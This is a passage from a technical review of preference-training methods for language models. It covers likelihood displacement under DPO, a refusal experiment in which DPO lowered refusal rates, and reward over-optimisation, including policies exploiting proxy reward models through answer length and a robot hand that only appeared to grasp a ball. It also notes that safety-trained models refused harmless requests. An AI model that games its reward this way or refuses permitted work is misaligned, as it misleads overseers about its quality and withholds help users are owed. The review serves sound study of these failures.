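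In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tracked where the lost probability went in a small network that chose among ten answers to four prompts. The chosen answers became more likely at first and less likely later, while the two answers that never appeared in the preference pairs gained probability. In language models, the gain may go mainly to tokens that were already likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Ren and Sutherland, who found that pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position, which they call the squeezing effect.

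Yan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the gradients. If the chosen answer is a thousand times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is a thousand times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. This imbalance appears only when changes are measured in probabilities. In log-probabilities, the DPO gradient always pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength. A full explanation therefore has to include how pushing the rejected answer down can also make the chosen answer less likely.

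### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which this happens. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was one word. After a round of SFT on the preferred word, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

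| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable gains by words with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

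When the two words were opposites, the notable gains in probability went to other forms of the preferred word, such as "yes" with a space before it. When the two words were close in meaning, words with the opposite meaning also gained. Earlier papers had blamed displacement on long answers, large numbers of training pairs or the SFT stage, but none of these is necessary for it. Razin and colleagues also saw similar results without SFT, and using IPO instead of DPO didn't prevent displacement.

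This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding $W$. The token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score makes the token more likely. To favour one token over another, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the first token's unembedding minus the second's. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

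In a simplified vocabulary of three words, each list is a single number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training to favour "No" over "Never" raises the hidden embedding, because −1 minus −2 is +1. An increase of 0.1 lowers the score of "No" by 0.1 and that of "Never" by 0.2, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1. "No" becomes less likely if "Yes" was initially more than half as likely as "Never".

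Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and training changes the unembeddings as well. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, the preferred word's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l} \rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add operation. The first term is large when the two words have similar unembeddings. The second is large when other likely words point in the direction of the update, as "Yes" does in the example.

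### Measuring how similar two answers are

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings themselves also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero if the two sums are the same and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. It can rise above zero if the rejected answer's sum points in the same direction and is longer. A higher score should mean more displacement.

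To test this, they scored every pair in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs, from the least similar to the most similar. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly. Training on the most similar pairs made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on the least similar pairs made them more likely. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data, before any preference training.

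### The refusal experiment

The safety experiment used unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues had the model write two answers, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same type. The researchers built separate pairs this way for Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs.

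On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models got worse on the prompts they had trained on, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. The training was not designed to preserve helpfulness, so the drop wasn't a trade-off with helpfulness either.

Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Choosing the better of two refusals is like preferring "No" to "Never". Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals.

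They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, measured by a length-corrected CHES score. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two answers of the same type. DPO on the filtered set raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO also worked without displacement on a different set of pairs, which had answers from many models and human labels.

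The experiment covers two small models and one benchmark, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always behaves this way. They leave open whether the filter would help in general instruction following, where discarding 85% or more of the pairs could do more harm than good.

### Pairs that differ in only a few words

Earlier in 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had argued in *Smaug* that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer when it differs from the rejected one in only a few words, as when two solutions to a maths problem differ in one digit. The tokens before that digit are the same in both answers, so their probabilities cancel in the margin and the loss does nothing to keep those tokens likely.

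Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The penalty is zero unless the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model. In the example where the chosen answer lost 10 and the rejected one 38, setting $\lambda = 5$ changes the bracket from 28 to −22. The loss rises from 0.06 to 2.3, so training strongly pushes the chosen answer's probability back up.

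The number of differing words poorly predicted which pairs cause displacement. When Razin and colleagues grouped the UltraFeedback pairs by this measure instead of the CHES score, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar hidden embeddings.

### Orders that DPO seldom reverses

The DPO loss also doesn't directly control which of the two answers is more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored 40% to 42%, or 53%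 to 54% after correcting for length. Perfect training on the true preference proportions would have given median scores between 73% and 99%.

The reference model accounts for much of the shortfall. Suppose it gives the rejected answer more probability than the chosen one, and let $c$ be the logarithm of the ratio. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the gap between the log-ratios reaches $c$, which requires the loss to fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that loss is 0.47 if the rejected answer starts out about 150 times as likely ($c = 5$), and 0.007 if $c$ is 50. Length alone can make $c$ this large, since 25 extra tokens in the chosen answer, each with a log-probability of −2, lower its total log-probability by 50. When $c$ is 50, the DPO gradient gives the pair less than 1% of the maximum weight by the time the order is about to change, so training on that pair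 has almost stopped.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained three models on HH-RLHF. In the run they describe in most detail, which used Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

Low ranking accuracy is a separate problem from displacement. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the chosen answer often remained more likely than the rejected one even as both became less likely. Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of quality, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues acknowledge, because a long, careful answer can be less likely than a short, bad one.

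### Keeping the total probability of a pair constant

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which cancels when DPO compares two answers. They argue that without it, the loss does nothing to preserve the balance between the labelled answers and all the others. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the only label says that B is better than A. DPO can satisfy the label by lowering the probabilities of both A and B, which makes C more likely even though nobody judged it.

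Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two labelled answers changes:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The bars mean that each probability is an average per token. In the example, A and B would keep their combined 70%, so B could gain only what A lost.

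Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with GPT-4's. The figure in brackets is the change, in points, in the model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
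| DPO | 21.7% (−3.3) | 23.7% (−2.8) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.1% (+0.5) | 20.1% (+3.9) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% (+1.4) | 18.2% (+0.8) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.0% (+3.0) | 25.5% (−1.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

N-DPO had the highest win rate on all three models and did better than DPO on the other tests. The SFT term and DPO-Positive protect the chosen answer more directly, but both had lower win rates than plain DPO on every model. Part of N-DPO's advantage may come from averaging over tokens, which plain DPO doesn't do. But in a further test, Im and colleagues found that the penalty improved results beyond what averaging alone achieved.

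### Changing the divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) examines the KL penalty as a possible cause of preferred answers becoming less likely. KL belongs to a family of divergences, each built from a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For KL, the function is $t \log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37.

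Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The best policy for that objective gives each labelled answer at most 37% of its original probability if some unlabelled answer has a reward at least as high. Avoiding this requires a penalty function whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or above, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one. They choose $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ and call the resulting loss SquaredPO, which replaces each $\log t$ in the DPO loss with $(\log t)/t$.

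With this change, a much smaller fall in the rejected answer's log-probability produces the same margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability stays the same and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by 28 under DPO to reach a scaled margin of 2.8, but by about 2.4 under SquaredPO.

Pipano and colleagues tested DPO and SquaredPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. After one, two and four passes through the data, DPO's summaries beat those of the original model in 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of comparisons. The figures for SquaredPO were 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen answers still lost probability under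 SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but they haven't proved that it is sufficient.

### What to do with close pairs

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement, but it also removes whatever a model could learn from them. Two newer methods keep close pairs and train on them differently, though each defines closeness its own way.

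In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce MixDPO, which runs DPO on UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 20.4% to 16.6%. Moving the cut-off so that more pairs went to SFT instead of DPO reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5% and then to 3.8%, both below plain DPO.

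Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, call a pair close if the reference model gives its two answers similar log-probabilities. Their method, ComPO, first presented in 2025, makes over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then updates the layer in the direction these checks indicate. A change that makes both answers less likely fails the check.

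On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO on all pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 32.6%. Dropping the close pairs gave 32.9%, and adding them back with ComPO gave 35.8%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rates were 24.1%, 23.9% and 26.2%, but ComPO also lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.4% to 10.5%. Removing close pairs barely changed the win rates, unlike in the refusal experiment, possibly because two answers can have similar probabilities without having similar hidden embeddings.

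Gains like these also need a wider comparison. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### When displacement does little harm

Developers have used DPO successfully in many models, so making the chosen answers less likely can't always do serious harm. Im and colleagues offer an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically lost about 10, enough to make the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. A model can become much less likely to use one exact wording and still write good answers. The same model's length-corrected win rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% under plain DPO.

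Chosen answers can also become less likely partway through training and still end up more likely than they were at the start. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports that the chosen answers' implicit reward rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. An implicit reward starts at zero, so the chosen answers were still more likely than before training. This isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, because their definition compares the end of training with the beginning.

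Safety training can also lead to too many refusals. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) taught base models from eight families to follow instructions, then ran DPO on a general safety dataset. They tracked the probability of the preferred answers in one of the models, Gemma-2, and found that it fell sharply. Yet across the eight families, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers. But the models refused too many harmless requests, and the quality of their answers declined.

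Cherednichenko and Klypa's method separately penalises any rise or fall in each labelled answer's probability from its original value. It prevented most of the displacement and came close to DPO's safety scores, without the extra refusals or the loss of quality.

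## Rising reward scores and falling quality as training goes on

Gao and colleagues (2022) found that the quality of policies trained against a learned reward model rises and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a very similar pattern for DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### A reward model in place of human judges

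Tracking quality throughout training takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both PPO (with no KL penalty in most runs) and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training. It generates $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Neither method used the gold scores, so those scores could show whether the answers were really improving.

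### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. If the original policy's gold score is zero, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The score rises faster at first with a larger $a$, and the gain disappears sooner with a larger $b$. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d$. The score returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

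Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000. For PPO, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. With a larger proxy, the gold score therefore peaked higher and later, but it didn't rise faster at the start. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

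### Why PPO favours overrated answers

A proxy's score can be treated as the gold score plus an error. If the errors are random and vary as much as the gold scores do, answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above average in gold score, because a high proxy score often reflects a positive error. PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely whether the score comes from quality or from error.

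Random errors explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls, because they shrink the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may give high scores to length itself. PPO can then push the policy towards answers longer than any the proxy was trained on, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

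### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 replaced the gold reward model and compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With small values of $\beta$, which allow the policy to move further, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Repeated training on the same pairs can't explain a decline that starts this early.

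The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower for the same $\beta$, as expected from a loss with a finite target.

When fitted to win rate instead of gold score, the PPO formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results show that win rate rises and then falls but don't establish the exact shape of the curve. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to win rate, so neither was useful for detecting the decline during training.

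### Why DPO over-optimises

DPO's implicit reward assigns a score to every possible answer, even though DPO doesn't score new answers during training. The policy is by definition the best one for that reward, so if the reward is too high for an answer nobody labelled, the policy also gives that answer too much probability.

The labels don't determine most of these scores. As in the three-answer example for IPO, the loss can be just as low when the model puts nearly all the probability on an answer that nobody judged.

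Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small network that chose paths through a tree, with three options at each step. They first gave the network supervised training on three paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the pair. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, which is consistent with the loss having many equally good solutions.

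They also suggest an explanation at the level of single tokens. In their analysis, the value of a partly written answer depends on the estimated values $Q(y)$ of all possible next tokens, including those that never appeared at that point in training:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely, nine with an estimated value of 0 and one with a mistaken estimate of 1. The formula gives $V = 0.16$ when $\beta = 1$ and $V = 0.77$ when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets one overestimate dominate, which could help explain why quality fell so early in those runs. None of the experiments tested this explanation separately.

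### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much PPO gains from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). They grouped the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length.

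| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate against SFT model, ordinary PPO | Win rate against SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

By this measure, longer answers accounted for 98%, 47% and 73% of the gain. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after PPO were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, longer answers accounted for 85% of the gain.

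PPO with a length-only reward did about as well as PPO with learned reward models, according to simulated judges that may be biased towards longer answers. But choosing the longest of eight SFT answers did worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than those from length-only PPO. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length.

The original preferences favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the label in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models exaggerated this preference, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward among answers to the same prompt.

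DPO can also exaggerate a small length difference in its training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, where chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The trained policy's answers were about twice as long. Length had little or no effect on the implicit reward of answers in the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward of the policy's own answers.

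Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the one that ends it, so the policy may learn to stop later. But chosen answers end with the same token, so this works only if the decrease from rejected answers is larger than the increase from chosen ones.

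### What a length correction does

Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5, which reduces the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

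On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the training data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With the correction, the win rate kept improving over two passes and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

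Correcting for length doesn't remove over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' length correction to the Reddit summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell. At low KL divergence, the corrected policy did worse than ordinary DPO. Training must therefore also exploit features other than length, though the smallest model relied on length the most.

### Early stopping

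The simplest defence is to stop training when answer quality is near its peak. The training loss doesn't show when that is, but developers can have a model judge sample answers at intervals and keep the best checkpoint, as long as they trust the judge. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* argues that early stopping isn't an option because developers can't monitor the quality of the answers during training. This seems too strong, since in the paper's experiments, writing answers to 805 prompts and having a 70-billion-parameter model judge them took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

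They can also limit the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of two sizes peaked in quality at almost the same divergence, so a limit found with a small policy might work for a larger one. The limit should also depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows that, in a simplified setting with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which justifies doubling the KL limit, but the best gain then rises by only about 41%.

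The paper tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold scores with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so the rule still needs testing with policy training and human labels.

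### A stronger KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

A strong penalty can also prevent some useful learning. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, the policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, although they still improved on the SFT models. The penalty nearly halved the length of the WebGPT answers but made the RLCD answers slightly longer.

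Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DPO. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 shortened answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 11% to 12%, but it also lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 10.2% to 9.3% for Mistral-7B and from 10.8% to 8.0% for Llama-3-8B.

### Reward-model ensembles

Another defence is to train several reward models and trust an answer's score less when the models' scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

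Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2 and 8, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3, because of a single high score that may be an error, but it ranks below the second if we compare their lowest scores, 2 and 3. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one model doesn't overrate it, and models trained on the same data may all overrate long answers.

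Experiments support ensembles as a partial remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues in which, according to its title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even when their members are small add-ons to a shared model.

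### A proposed guarantee for DPO

PEPO, introduced in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, applies the ensemble idea to DPO. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them so that an answer is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonably high probability.

The paper proves a limit on how far PEPO can fall short of any other policy $\pi^*$ on the true reward minus the KL penalty. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most on the order of

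$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}}, \qquad C^* = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO uses the largest such value for any policy, so one possible answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data would raise it to at least a million.

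The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can set the probability of each answer separately, and that the number of prompts and answers is finite. The limit grows in proportion to the number of answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, so the guarantee isn't useful for a real language model.

The main experiments also used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. On one type of GPU, evaluating an 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.25 hours with the approximation and 80 hours with the exact method. With enough policies in the ensemble, the approximation's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. At its best checkpoint, the Llama version beat the original model in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 69.7% for DPO with an SFT term.

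### Fresh labels

Over-optimisation depends on the policy moving away from the answers that people have judged, so developers can also collect new judgements as it moves. Reusing old judgements doesn't help in the same way. In one test by Gao and colleagues, training the proxy on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

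They also used their PPO formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should add $b\,d \log k$ to the gold score. If $d is the distance at which a single round's gold score peaks, that score is $b\,d$, and three rounds would more than double it. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds.

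*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy in each round worked most reliably, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

### What a gold reward model can't show

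A gold reward model shows how well a proxy reproduces its rankings of answers, but those rankings may not reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. If a gold model has learned to reward answers that merely look right, its score will keep rising as the policy produces more of them. Gao and colleagues also based the gold model and the proxies on GPT-3, so the models may share errors that the gold score can't reveal.

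GPT-4 has known biases as a judge. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the win rates it gave a group of models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. They suspect that DPO's early peak on HH-RLHF partly reflects this bias, because the answers quickly became longer and GPT-4 scored them higher for their length.

Singhal and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which human preference for a policy's answers also dropped once the reward passed a certain level. The rise and fall is therefore not just a product of artificial judges, but people may start to prefer an earlier version of the policy at a different KL divergence from the one where a gold score peaks.

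## PPO and DPO compared on safe dialogue and programming contests

PPO and DPO can both over-optimise, and in early 2024 the evidence was mixed on which trains the better model. OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude, while DPO models did well on academic benchmarks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in theory and in experiments on dialogue and programming problems. PPO did better in almost every comparison, with its largest lead on programming. Later experiments suggest that much of PPO's advantage came from training on fresh answers rather than from its loss.

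### Policies that DPO allows and PPO doesn't

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss. They assume that PPO finds the exact best policy for a reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible, so the theorem doesn't cover the difficulties of real PPO training. DPO's derivation shows that the best policy for a reward model has the same loss on the pairs as the reward model itself, so no policy can fit the pairs better than the best-fitting reward model does. A policy that exploits flaws in such a reward model is therefore also a valid DPO solution.

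The reverse is false. Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the only label prefers the first to the second.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$. This loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so the policy can put 90% of its probability on an answer that nobody judged. PPO's best policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so it gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

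But a real language model never gives an answer zero probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 0.1% and splits the rest equally between the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's best policy also puts 90% on the third answer if the reward model scores it just 0.84 above the first. The label doesn't cover the third answer, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still wrongly score it that high. When the reference model gives every answer some probability, any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, and the theorem's distinction no longer holds.

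PPO and DPO can both favor answers missing from the preference data, but they differ in how likely they are to do so. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. The reward model and DPO both overrated some such answers, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-answer example lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. In their stricter version, the implicit reward is nearly right for both answers that the reference model can give. If it is 0.01 too low for each and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's policy gives those two answers only 90.5% of the time, and the other 9.5% goes to the third answer, which the reference model never gives. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO fails in the same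 way if the reward model's scores can be arbitrarily large, but they prove that when scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of PPO's best policy from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$.

This limit is loose in practice. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and used $\beta = 0.1$, which allows a divergence of up to 400. In summarisation experiments by Song and colleagues, DPO policies had no such limit and reached divergences of only 45 and 69.

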